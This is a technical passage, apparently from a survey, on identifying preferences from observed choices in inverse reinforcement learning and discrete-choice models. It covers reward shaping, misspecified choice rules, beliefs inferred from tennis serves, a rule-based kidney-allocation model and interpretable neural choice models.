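| Stay at the cottage | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Drive to the city | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |

An endless stay at the cottage is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to him. In the shaped version, he gets all of this value in advance, discounted by one week, when he sets out for the coast. He then gets nothing for being there and loses the value if he leaves.

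Under either reward function, he leaves the city in 71% of the weeks he spends there and stays at the cottage in 71% of his weeks there. One reward function describes a man who likes the coast, and the other describes a man who doesn't care where he lives but loves driving to the coast and hates driving back. We can't tell from his moves which description is right, however long we watch him.

Then a landslide closes the road to the coast. He can still set out, but he always ends up back in the city. Under the true reward function, staying and setting out are now equally good, so he would choose between them at random. If that function penalized driving at all, he would mostly stay at home. The shaped reward function still gives him 9 for every attempt, so it predicts that he will keep setting out weekly, missing a week about once in 150 years.

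The prediction is absurd because he gets the 9 for attempting the trip, whether or not he arrives. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Ng and colleagues defined shaping by the state the person actually reaches. In that version, a failed attempt has a reward of 0, and the best behaviour stays the same in every environment with the same discount factor. But no attempt failed while the road was open, so we can't tell from the record what a failed attempt is worth to him.

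### How many reward functions fit

If the transition probabilities and discount factor are known, potential shaping is the only ambiguity in the reward function. Kang credits this result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who published it in 2002. Equivalently, Cao and colleagues state that for any assignment of values to states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour.

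Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the record supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which is one too few per state. The small bus example has four rewards but only two independent probabilities. Rust's model has 90 states and two actions, so without further assumptions 90 of its 180 rewards could be set freely. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the rewards for events that never happen can also be set freely.

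The problem would be worse if people never made apparent mistakes. Cao and colleagues note that if someone always takes the single best action, we could explain their choices by giving that action any positive reward and all the others zero. Occasional lapses show how close the alternatives are in value, but only in units of the noise, as with single choices.

### Assumptions that pick one reward function

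Rust avoided the problem by assuming a straight-line formula, which reduced the 180 rewards to two numbers. Shaping would nearly always produce rewards that don't fit a straight line, so the assumption rules out nearly all the competing reward functions. But the formula has to be right, and a good fit doesn't confirm that it is, though a bad fit can reveal that it's wrong. For example, a formula with one coefficient for weeks on the coast perfectly fits the choices of the man with the cottage, but so does a formula with one coefficient for each direction of the drive.

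**Anchor actions.** Econometricians often assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. The rest follows from the rearranged choice rule of Hotz and Miller. If $a_s$ is the anchor in state s, then

$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a_s)\, V(s') - \ln P(a_s|s)$$

Only V is unknown. There is one equation for each state, and together they have exactly one solution. The other rewards are then

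$$r(s,a) = V(s) + \ln P(a|s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V(s')$$

An analyst might naturally anchor the rewards of the man with the cottage by setting the reward for staying put to zero, but this wrongly assumes that a week of staying put is worth the same to him in both places. He stays in the city in 28.9% of his weeks there, so V(A) = 0.9 V(A) + 1.241, which gives V(A) = 12.41. The same calculation gives V(B) = 3.41. The reward for driving to the cottage is then 12.41 − 0.34 − 0.9 × 3.41 = 9. This is the shaped reward function from before, and it makes the same prediction about the landslide. The assumption about staying put is the only error, since the arithmetic is correct and the model fits every choice.

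Experts disagree about how serious an assumption this is. Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right, because an anchor doesn't restrict the behaviour the model can fit but does affect what the model predicts when the environment changes.

Some anchors are easier to defend, such as a zero reward for quitting a serialised story, because a reader who quits gets nothing more from it and doesn't come back. Van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing the average reward in each state under some fixed way of choosing is also enough, and that this average can come from a separate dataset that records rewards. For a bus company, that dataset might be its repair invoices.

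**State-only rewards.** We could also assume that rewards depend only on where the person is, not on what he does. This rules out the shaped reward function in the cottage example, because the shaped reward for a week in the city depends on whether he then drives or stays. The assumption leaves only reward functions that differ from the true one by the same constant everywhere.

Unlike an anchor, the assumption that rewards depend only on the state can be tested against his choices. If it holds, the log odds of leaving the city and the log odds of staying at the cottage both equal 0.9 × (V(B) − V(A)), so the two probabilities must match. If he left the city in 60% of weeks and stayed at the cottage in 80%, no state-only reward function would fit. Cao and colleagues derive the general version of this test.

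If rewards depend only on states, actions can't have costs or pleasures of their own, so petrol and engines, for example, would have to be free. Rawat and Rust write that economic applications rarely meet this condition. Kang adds that Fu and colleagues' adversarial method, which relies on state-only rewards, also requires that choices link all the states together and that training reach its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity can return.

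### Observing more than one environment

While the landslide closes the road, staying and setting out both leave the man in the city, so any preference between them must come from their immediate rewards. If he sets out half the time, those rewards are equal. The log odds of 0.9 that he showed when the road was open must then come entirely from future value, so V(B) is higher than V(A) by 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. From this, the analyst can work out that a week at the cottage has a reward 1 higher than a week in the city.

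Cao and colleagues prove in general that if two decision-makers share a reward function but face sufficiently different transition probabilities or have different discount factors, their behaviour determines the rewards up to a constant. A difference in patience helps because impatient people give more weight to immediate rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, the true reward function predicts that the man will leave the city in 62% of weeks, and the shaped one predicts 99%.

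In a simulation with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues gave an algorithm the exact transition probabilities and the exact choice probabilities of someone with a discount factor of 0.95. From six random starting points, the algorithm found reward functions that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, but all of them were wrong. When the researchers added the choices of someone with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.25, every run recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with small numerical errors.

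Real data rarely come in such pairs. The analyst needs either one person whose tastes stayed the same when the environment changed or two people who want the same things, and must also know how patient they are. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the rewards. The analyst can often detect that two people have different rewards because no single reward function fits both their records, at least when they have many actions to choose from.

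The leftover constant is usually harmless, since adding 1 to the reward of every week wouldn't change where the man goes. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that this holds only when choices don't affect how long the sequence lasts. A driver's trip ends at the destination, so an extra reward of 1 for every road segment would make detours attractive.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate from the transition probabilities whether the environments differ enough, so an analyst can check before collecting any choices. Two environments were enough in all 100 randomly generated examples. Two were also enough in a grid of 100 squares where walkers sometimes slipped in a random direction, and the environments differed only in how often they slipped.

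They also prove that in some cases no number of people or environments is enough. This happens whenever part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does. Suppose the man enjoys sunny weeks equally in both places. He can't control the weather, so this enjoyment never affects his choices and nobody could infer it from them. If he enjoyed sunshine more at the cottage, that difference could show up in his choices, because he can decide to go there.

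### Predictions that don't need the true reward function

An analyst who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to know which reward function is right. Rolland and colleagues simulated walkers on a grid with wind, which the walkers couldn't influence. After the researchers had observed four walkers facing different winds, observing more added no information about the rewards. The recovered reward function was still wrong, but it correctly predicted the best behaviour under a new wind pattern. Their general condition is that predictions carry over to a new environment exactly when observing someone there would reveal nothing more about the rewards.

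They found the same in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls at random. The choices of two firms facing different amounts of randomness didn't determine the reward function, but did determine how a firm would behave in a third, much more volatile environment. The researchers could recover the rewards exactly if they assumed them to be a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment.

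**Comparing policies.** Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the log-probability reward, although it explains nothing, is enough to compare two policies in the original environment. Shaping changes the total value of every policy by the same amount, so the differences between policies stay the same. Starting with a worn engine, never replacing it has a total discounted cost of 10, and replacing every worn engine has a cost of 15.79. Under the log-probability reward, these costs are 2.55 and 8.34. The difference is 5.79 in both cases, so the bus company could compare the two policies without knowing what an engine costs.

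**Removing an option.** The same reasoning lets an analyst predict what people will do when an action is no longer available. Shaping changes the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, so removing one action doesn't affect the differences between the rest. In the landslide example, the man could still set out but ended up somewhere else. A forecast is therefore more reliable when a bus route is cancelled than when the bus still runs but no longer reaches the beach.

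**Changing a price.** If engines become more expensive by a fixed amount, say 0.5 in the model's units, every reward function in the set gives the same forecast, because subtracting 0.5 from the reward of each replacement leaves the functions related by the same shaping as before. If the price rises by 10%, the forecasts disagree, because the increase depends on the reward function. It is 0.3 with the true replacement cost, but with the log-probability reward it is 0.15 for a worn engine and 0.23 for a fresh one.

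Forecasts for a new discount factor or new transition probabilities generally depend on the chosen reward function. Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues studied such questions in 2021 and concluded with a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism", as quoted by Rawat and Rust. A sensible check is to repeat the forecast with a second plausible anchor and see whether it changes.

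### Which trade-offs are safe to state

We can safely say how much better one action is than another in the same state, counting everything that follows. For a worn engine, keeping it is better than replacing it by 1.24, the log odds that the manager keeps it, as long as his circumstances stay the same.

It is also safe to compare immediate rewards when two actions in the same state lead to the same future, because shaping then adds the same amount to both. The traveller's choice between two trains meets this condition if she arrives in the same situation either way, so shaping doesn't change her figure of 12 euros an hour. If the slow train makes her miss dinner, the figure also includes the value she places on dinner. Omitted attributes, such as a guaranteed seat, can still distort it.

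Comparisons between states are much less secure. For our man, a week at the cottage is worth 1 more than a week in the city, but his choices on the open road support this only with an extra assumption. With a different assumption, the same choices would equally support the claim that the two are worth the same.

The estimated cost of replacing an engine also depends on the analyst's assumptions. If the analyst had set the reward for keeping an engine to zero in both states, the same record of choices would have implied that replacing a worn engine costs 1.1 and replacing a fresh one costs 2.1, instead of 3 for either. In all of these versions, the advantage of keeping over replacing is 1 greater for a fresh engine than for a worn one. We can interpret that 1 as the cost of running a worn engine only if we assume that a replacement costs the same in both states.

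Rust's ratio of 3,700 months of extra operating cost to one replacement similarly assumes that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage. If old engines sell for less as scrap, the model counts each month's loss of scrap value as part of the cost of running the bus. Anyone who quotes the ratio should state this assumption.

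## When people err, use shortcuts or hold false beliefs

The assumptions in the last section, such as knowing the reward of one action, lead to the right reward function only if the analyst also uses the right choice rule. Most of the methods so far use the logit rule, under which people err at random and seldom make serious mistakes. But many real mistakes are systematic, and an observer can easily take them for preferences.

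Suppose our traveller is half asleep on 30% of mornings and boards the slow train out of habit, whatever the fares. On other mornings she follows the logit rule with her usual coefficients. Over many mornings, she takes the fast train 39.4% of the time when it costs 8 euros and 30.6% of the time when it costs 10. A plain logit model can fit both shares exactly, but its estimate of the value of an hour of her time is a little over 2 euros instead of 12. The cost coefficient shrinks by about a quarter and the time coefficient by about 85%, because the model has no term for habit and her sleepy mornings can only be fitted as a lack of interest in saving time.

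An analyst who knew about the habit could allow for it and recover the 12 euros. More varied fares would also show that the model is wrong. If the fast train were free for a month, the fitted model would predict that she takes it on 75% of mornings, but she would take it on only 63%. But some wrong choice rules never lead to bad predictions that an analyst can notice, no matter how much data the analyst collects.

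### Opposite wishes, same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer about a person without assuming anything about how rational she is. They divide the person into a reward function R and a planner p, which is everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her biases. Her behaviour is p(R). The observer sees only this behaviour and has to infer both R and p from it.

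Now define the opposite planner, −p, as one that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. The two minus signs cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

In the logit rule, this means making β negative and reversing every utility. Our traveller may dislike long and expensive trips and tend to choose the train she prefers, or she may love such trips and tend to choose the train she likes less. Both versions take the fast train 56% of the time at the original fares, and their probabilities would also match at any other fares. The trade-off ratio is the same too, because 0.05 / 0.25 equals −0.05 / −0.25. But a faster and cheaper service would make the first version better off and the second worse off.

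There are stranger explanations too:

| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Usually takes the train she likes more | Short, cheap trips |
| Usually takes the train she likes less | Long, expensive trips |
| Does the same thing whatever she wants | Nothing in particular |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid doing exactly what she does |

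Watching the person in a second environment doesn't remove this ambiguity, though it often removes the one left by potential shaping. Even an observer who knew what she would do in every possible situation couldn't choose between the rows. Any reward function fits her behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that this makes it risky to act on her behalf. Whatever the observer does for her, the loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

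### Why simplicity does not help

It is tempting to reply that a lover of long journeys who keeps defeating herself is a far-fetched explanation, and that we should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann make this idea precise by measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They then argue that simplicity doesn't favour the right pair:

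1. A program that contains a planner and a reward function needs only one more instruction to produce the behaviour, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Anyone who has a program for the behaviour can turn it into one of the last three rows of the table with a few lines of code. For the person who wants nothing in particular, they add a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores it. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
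3. Any pair becomes its opposite with two minus signs, so the opposite is about as simple as the original.
4. The right pair is probably more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify when and how much the person errs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The right pair has to separate all such effects from what people really want.

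The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about which choices are irrational, across and within cultures, and that the same person can change her mind. But the third step is a problem even without the fourth, because it means we can't use simplicity to tell whether the traveller likes or dislikes long trips. The third step assumes only that the programming language has a short way of writing a minus sign. Someone could invent a language in which the right pair has a one-letter name, but they would have to know the right pair first. Measures of complexity that include running time don't solve the problem either.

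### Assumptions and evidence that could settle it

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions.

One such assumption might be that people choose well when a choice is easy and familiar. If our traveller takes the faster of two trains with the same fare, this assumption rules out the possibility that she loves long trips. Her choice alone does not rule it out, because someone who believed that people make their worst mistakes in easy choices would draw the opposite conclusion.

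Armstrong and Mindermann also describe an early attempt to assume less, in which researchers start with a planner close to the logit rule and adjust it to fit the data. Another approach is to learn how people plan from tasks with known rewards, then assume that they plan the same way elsewhere. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks, and concluded in 2019 that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

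Evidence other than choices could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. In this situation, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

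Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning might be able to tell whether she wants money or wants Bob to win. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half. If she wants Bob to win, she estimates it from his behaviour and calls when it is below one half. The observer would still have to identify which part of her reasoning represents the chance of winning, which is easy in a program with labelled variables but hard in a brain. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but only if we assume she then plays sensibly. We could also ask her, though people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

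### How much a wrong choice rule matters

Analysts know something about how people choose, but the rule they use to describe it is somewhat wrong, and they know this. It therefore matters whether a slightly wrong rule leads to only a slightly wrong utility function.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases in randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. They inferred the rewards once with the correct model of each bias and once with the logit rule. Wrongly assuming the logit rule made the inference far less accurate than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes for a small reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. An observer who assumes the logit rule concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. With the right model, a biased person's behaviour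 can reveal more about her rewards than rational behaviour would.

Some errors in the rule are harmless. In a model of single choices, for example, a wrong assumption about the size of the noise only rescales the utilities. A wrong discount factor does more harm. Suppose the rewards of the man with the cottage depend only on where he is. If the analyst believes his discount factor is 0.5 when it is really 0.9, she will infer from the same moves that a week at the cottage is worth 1.8 more than a week in the city, instead of 1 more.

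Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, develop a general theory of such errors. They consider three standard models, in which people always take the best action, follow the logit rule or maximise causal entropy. For each, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far actual behaviour can depart from the model before the inferred reward function is wrong. They do not expect anyone to find a completely correct model outside very narrow domains. For example, a constant discount factor is a standard assumption, but many psychological studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, more steeply over short delays than long ones. They also cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that wrong assumptions about a person's available options can be catastrophic in some cases.

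In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that small errors in the assumed rule for how a person chooses can lead to a very wrong reward function. When actions are continuous, the assumed rule can be arbitrarily close to the person's real rule in every situation, and the squared error in the inferred reward can still exceed half of its largest possible value.

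Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ describes her preference, with values near 0 meaning that she likes low numbers and values near 1 that she likes high ones. Suppose that θ is near 0, but that she greatly overvalues a tiny interval around the number 1. The observer sees her pick 1 and concludes that θ is near 1. Because the interval is so small, the way she chooses hardly differs from the way the observer assumes she does, but her one recorded choice lies inside it. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the person's error would have to affect exactly the actions that were recorded.

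The encouraging result limits the error when the rules are better behaved:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \leq \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde{\theta}$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. D is the divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and those of the assumed rule, averaged over the situations she meets. If the rule gives an action a 50% probability and she takes it 71% of the time, D is 0.09. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of each action changes with the parameters.

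The result requires that if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that this fails even in a simple grid of nine squares, where going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The bound is also loose. It limits the squared error, so an analyst has to cut D to a quarter to halve the guaranteed error. Hong and colleagues also bound D itself when the only mistake is a wrong discount factor. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.95, their formula guarantees only that D is at most 40. By comparison, a rule that gave a 1% chance to something the person always does would have a D of 4.6. The theorem shows that errors shrink as D approaches zero, but it gives little information about their size for a realistic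 rule.

The experiments are more reassuring. Hong and colleagues simulated walkers on small grids who could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1. The walkers moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some underestimated this risk and others were too short-sighted, but the observer assumed that they followed the logit rule with correct beliefs and patience. Small differences between the actual and assumed behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal.

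The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumes near-perfect play would misjudge where they were trying to land. The estimate of the pad's location became more accurate as the researchers shifted the assumption from near-perfect play towards the way people actually played.

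This was a fairly easy test, because the reward function had only one unknown number. The "actual" human behaviour also came from a program trained to imitate all ten people together. Outside an experiment, the analyst wouldn't know which way to adjust the assumed rule.

### Beliefs mistaken for preferences

The methods in Rawat and Rust's survey assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, so a false belief can distort the inferred rewards even when the person chooses perfectly. Suppose a tennis player serves left half the time and right half the time, and wins 60% of points when he serves left and 70% when he serves right. His choices could mean either that he knows these figures and likes something about serving left enough to make up for a drop of 10 percentage points in his chance of winning, or that he only wants to win and wrongly believes both directions work equally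 well.

We have a good idea of what professional tennis players want, so Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, assumed that servers want to win and inferred their beliefs from where they serve. They used crowdsourced match records showing whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body. They estimated from the outcomes how often each kind of serve landed in and how often the server then won the rally.

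According to game theory, a tennis server should mix his serves unpredictably so that every direction gives him the same chance of winning the point. If one direction gave a better chance, he could gain by using it more. Anderson and colleagues tested this prediction for ten pairings of top players and rejected it for most of them. They then calculated the best direction for each serve in a game, given the score and the directions of recent serves. Raising a server's chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises his chance of winning the game from 50% to 62.3%.

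To infer beliefs, they looked for chances of success that would make the players' actual serves nearly optimal. The answer depended on how far ahead they assumed the server was looking:

| Server and receiver | Games won | Expected by a server who plans the whole game | Expected by a server who plans one point at a time | Predicted with the best serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2% | 65.0% | 70.6% | 91.6% |
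| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9% | 79.7% | 85.0% | 93.7% |
| Nadal to Federer | 78.6% | 64.1% | 80.7% | 88.4% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81.0% | 75.9% | 81.8% | 87.7% |

If Nadal plans the whole game when he serves to Federer, he must be very pessimistic about his serve. If he plans one point at a time, he has a realistic idea of how often he wins but is wrong about which directions work best. So inferring beliefs from choices requires an assumption about planning, just as inferring rewards does. Here, there is a basis for choosing between models because some fit better than others. Of the ten pairings, planning one point at a time fitted best for four, one serve at a time for three, and the whole game for one. For the other two, a model that only described the players' habits fitted best.

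Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players are good at optimising but have inaccurate beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths. An analyst who assumed the players' beliefs were accurate would have had to explain the same serves by a preference for serving in certain directions.

Researchers disagree about whether players serve badly. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) studied nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit the theory very closely. Anderson and colleagues respond that earlier studies looked at individual points and ignored serves to the body, which makes small differences harder to detect. A reviewer suggested that players may know things the record leaves out, such as an injury. Anderson and colleagues reply that the serves they propose use only public information and would still win more often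 on average.

This reply is reasonable, but the predicted gains also assume that the receiver doesn't adapt. Anderson and colleagues expect he eventually would, so they don't recommend that players adopt these serves. They say only field experiments could settle this. The inferred beliefs would also be wrong if servers had other aims, such as hiding a favourite serve until a more important point.

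### Models built from the rules people use

Many shortcuts are simple enough to build into a model. As the interviews about kidney patients showed, some people treat having dependents as a yes-or-no matter. Cousins and colleagues designed a model that can learn such rules from a person's choices. It works in two stages. First, it edits each feature of each patient, for example by ignoring it, applying a threshold or flattening it so that additional amounts count for less. Then it combines the edited values and compares the patients:

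$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \big[h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)\big]\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two patients' values for feature i, $h_i$ is the editing function for that feature, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference in scores into a probability. For the yes-or-no rule, $h_i$ is 0 for a patient without dependents and the same positive number for any patient with dependents.

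Cousins and colleagues derive the model from five axioms:

- **Complementarity:** The order in which the two patients appear makes no difference.
- **Weak transitivity:** The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C.
- **Codomain span:** For any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is another possible patient who would produce that probability.
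- **Noninteractive compositionality:** If we know how changing each of two features separately affects the choice, we can work out the effect of changing both.
- **Conditionally interactive compositionality:** The same is true except for certain features that provide context. This allows the number of dependents, for instance, to change how much extra years of life count.

The first three axioms imply that each patient has a single score and that only the difference between scores matters. Adding the fourth makes the score a sum of editing functions, one per feature. Replacing the fourth with the fifth lets the editing functions depend on the context. If the editing functions are straight lines and σ is the logistic curve, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

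These axioms are weaker than many classical ones, but they still exclude some real shortcuts. Some people in the interviews counted how many features favoured each patient. Consider three patients:

| Patient | Decades of life gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A beats B on decades and dependents, B beats C on decades and waiting time, and C beats A on dependents and waiting time. Someone who picks whichever option wins on more features therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no set of scores can reproduce those choices. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions sometimes violate their axioms, which they say describe how a person would ideally decide.

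They tested the model on two sets of choices between kidney patients, with 15 participants in the first study and 40 in the second. The patients in the first study differed in their number of dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes. The second used five features, including years waiting and obesity. Each participant had judged patients over ten days, which left an average of about 383 usable answers per person in the first study and 330 in the second. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person with 70% of the answers and tested it on the rest. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed rules from the interviews:

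| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

For real people, the two-stage model predicted no better than logistic regression in the first study and barely better in the second. Its advantage was clearer for the five simulated decision-makers. It predicted all of them better than logistic regression and the neural network did, except the one who only counted features. One of the five gave a point for a longer gain in life, a point for having any dependents and a point for more than six years of waiting, with some random noise added to the totals. The model found both thresholds in this rule, for dependents and for waiting time.

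### One participant, two readings

Two models can predict a person's choices about equally well and still describe that person differently. For participant P4 in the first study, the two-stage model predicted 78% of the test choices correctly and logistic regression predicted 76%. This difference is too small to favour either model, because the accuracy of each varied by 4 or 5 percentage points between random splits of the data.

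According to both models, P4 cares most about dependents and drinking and hardly at all about past crimes. The two-stage model also indicates that a patient's first dependent matters much more to P4 than the second, and that extra decades of life count only for patients without dependents. A decision tree, which was correct 70% of the time, showed the same two patterns and the importance of dependents and drinking, but it did not show that past crimes hardly matter to P4.

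These differences change the trade-offs. Logistic regression has one coefficient for a decade of life and one for a dependent, so it implies that a fixed number of extra decades always makes up for having one fewer dependent. In the two-stage model, no fixed number does. Suppose an extra decade adds 0.9 to the score of a patient without dependents and nothing to anyone else's, and a third of patients have no dependents. A linear model might then estimate that a decade adds about 0.3 for everyone, which is a third of the true value for patients without dependents and too high for the rest, whose true value is zero.

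The most useful test would show P4 pairs of patients who have the same number of dependents, at least one each, and differ only in how many decades they would gain. Logistic regression predicts that P4 will tend to choose the patient who gains more, while the two-stage model predicts that P4 will choose each about half the time.

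## Neural models that keep their trade-offs readable

With a few hundred answers per person, a neural network predicted choices between kidney patients no better than logistic regression. Flexible models often predict better than a linear logit when they have thousands of choices by many people, because they can find thresholds and interactions that the analyst left out. But ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions, so such a model can fit past choices well and still imply that raising a price raises demand.

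Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, tested two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and Mitra. These are large neural networks that predict a missing column of a table from example rows without further training. In one test, on a survey about internet-connected wearable devices, both models predicted people's choices about 4 percentage points more accurately than a logit model. But a slight increase in a device's price lowered its predicted probability of being chosen in only 41% of cases with TabPFN and 46% with Mitra. When the price of one device rose by 10%, TabPFN predicted that its market share would rise by 4.4 percentage points, while the logit model predicted a fall of 4.8.

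Checking predictions won't reveal such errors, because many different networks fit the same choices about equally well. According to *A Neural-embedded Choice Model* (Han, Zegras and colleagues, 2020), Shenhao Wang and Jinhua Zhao found in 2018 that the value of time in a neural network could be negative, zero or infinite. The values were reasonable only when averaged over many training runs or many people. Researchers have therefore designed models in which a network computes part of the utility function and the rest stays readable.

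### A linear part plus a learned part

Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, split the systematic utility of each option in two:

$$V = \beta \cdot x + r(z)$$

Here x contains the attributes whose trade-offs the analyst wants to know (such as time and fare), z contains everything else, and r is a neural network. In this model, called L-MNL, the ratio of the time coefficient to the fare coefficient is the value of time, as in a plain logit. The variables in z have no such readable coefficients, because their effects are inside the network.

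The network must not receive time or fare as inputs, because part of their effect would then move into r, and the coefficients would show only what is left. Sifringer and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 sets of 1,000 simulated choices. With L-MNL, the estimated ratio of two coefficients was off by 11% on average, about the same as with a logit that had exactly the right formula. When the network also received the attributes in the linear part, the average error was 460%. Inputs that are close substitutes for an attribute can also distort the coefficients. L-MNL did almost as well as the correct model when the correlation between a variable in the network and one in the linear part was 0.4 or less, but its advantage over a misspecified logit disappeared above 0.8.

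They also applied the model to the Swissmetro survey of 1998, in which Swiss travellers chose between a train, a car and a proposed underground magnetic train. The coefficients of a standard logit imply that an hour is worth 116 francs. In the L-MNL with only time, cost and frequency in the linear part, the figure is 64 francs, and this model predicted held-out choices much better. (The paper prints the ratio the other way up, as cost over time.)

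Han and colleagues object that r(z) can only make an option more or less attractive as a whole. If income is in z, the model can learn that high earners like trains, but not that they mind fares less, so it assigns everyone the same value of time.

### Coefficients that depend on the person

In TasteNet, the model that Han and colleagues propose instead, the network produces the coefficients. With two attributes, a simple version is

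$$V = -e^{a(z)} \times \text{time} - e^{b(z)} \times \text{cost}$$

where z now contains only personal characteristics, and a and b are outputs of the network. Because an exponential is always positive, more time or a higher cost always lowers utility. Each person's value of time is $e^{a(z)-b(z)}$, so an analyst can look it up for anyone. The network's weights don't explain why it has that value, but the analyst can plot it against income while holding the other characteristics fixed. The model still assumes that the fiftieth minute matters as much as the tenth, unless the analyst adds a curve by hand.

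Han and colleagues simulated 14,000 choices from a known utility function to test whether TasteNet could recover it. In the simulation, the value of time depended on income, working hours and combinations of the two. A logit without the combinations misjudged individual values of time by 10% on average, and TasteNet by 0.3%. For 200 new people with a wider mix of characteristics, the errors were 14% for the logit and 1.6% for TasteNet. The test favoured TasteNet, because the simulated people followed exactly the kind of formula it assumes.

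On the Swissmetro survey, TasteNet estimated the average value of an hour on the train at 140 francs, compared with 111 for the most detailed logit in the study. The increase came mainly from people with very high values. Han and colleagues trust the higher figure because TasteNet predicted held-out choices better, but better predictions alone can't show that a value of time is right. L-MNL also predicted better than its logit, yet it gave a lower value of time than that logit did. The two studies cleaned the data differently and started from different logits, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

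### Corrections that depend on the other options

Wong and Farooq (2019), in *ResLogit*, start with a linear utility for each option and add a correction that depends on the utilities of all the options. With one layer, the corrected utility of option i is

$$V_i - \ln\Big(1 + \exp\big(\textstyle\sum_j \theta_{ij} V_j\big)\Big)$$

The number $\theta_{ij}$ describes how option j affects option i. Including these effects can reduce the logit rule's problem with near-identical options. In one example, a car and two identical buses all have the same linear utility, so a logit gives each a third of the trips, although one would expect the car to keep half. Wong and Farooq chose values of θ by hand that give the car 47% and each bus 27%.

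The trade-off ratio can still be read from the model. For our traveller, an extra minute on the fast train lowers the train's linear utility as much as an extra 20 cents in fare does. The correction depends on the train's time and fare only through that utility, so the two changes have the same effect on every choice probability.

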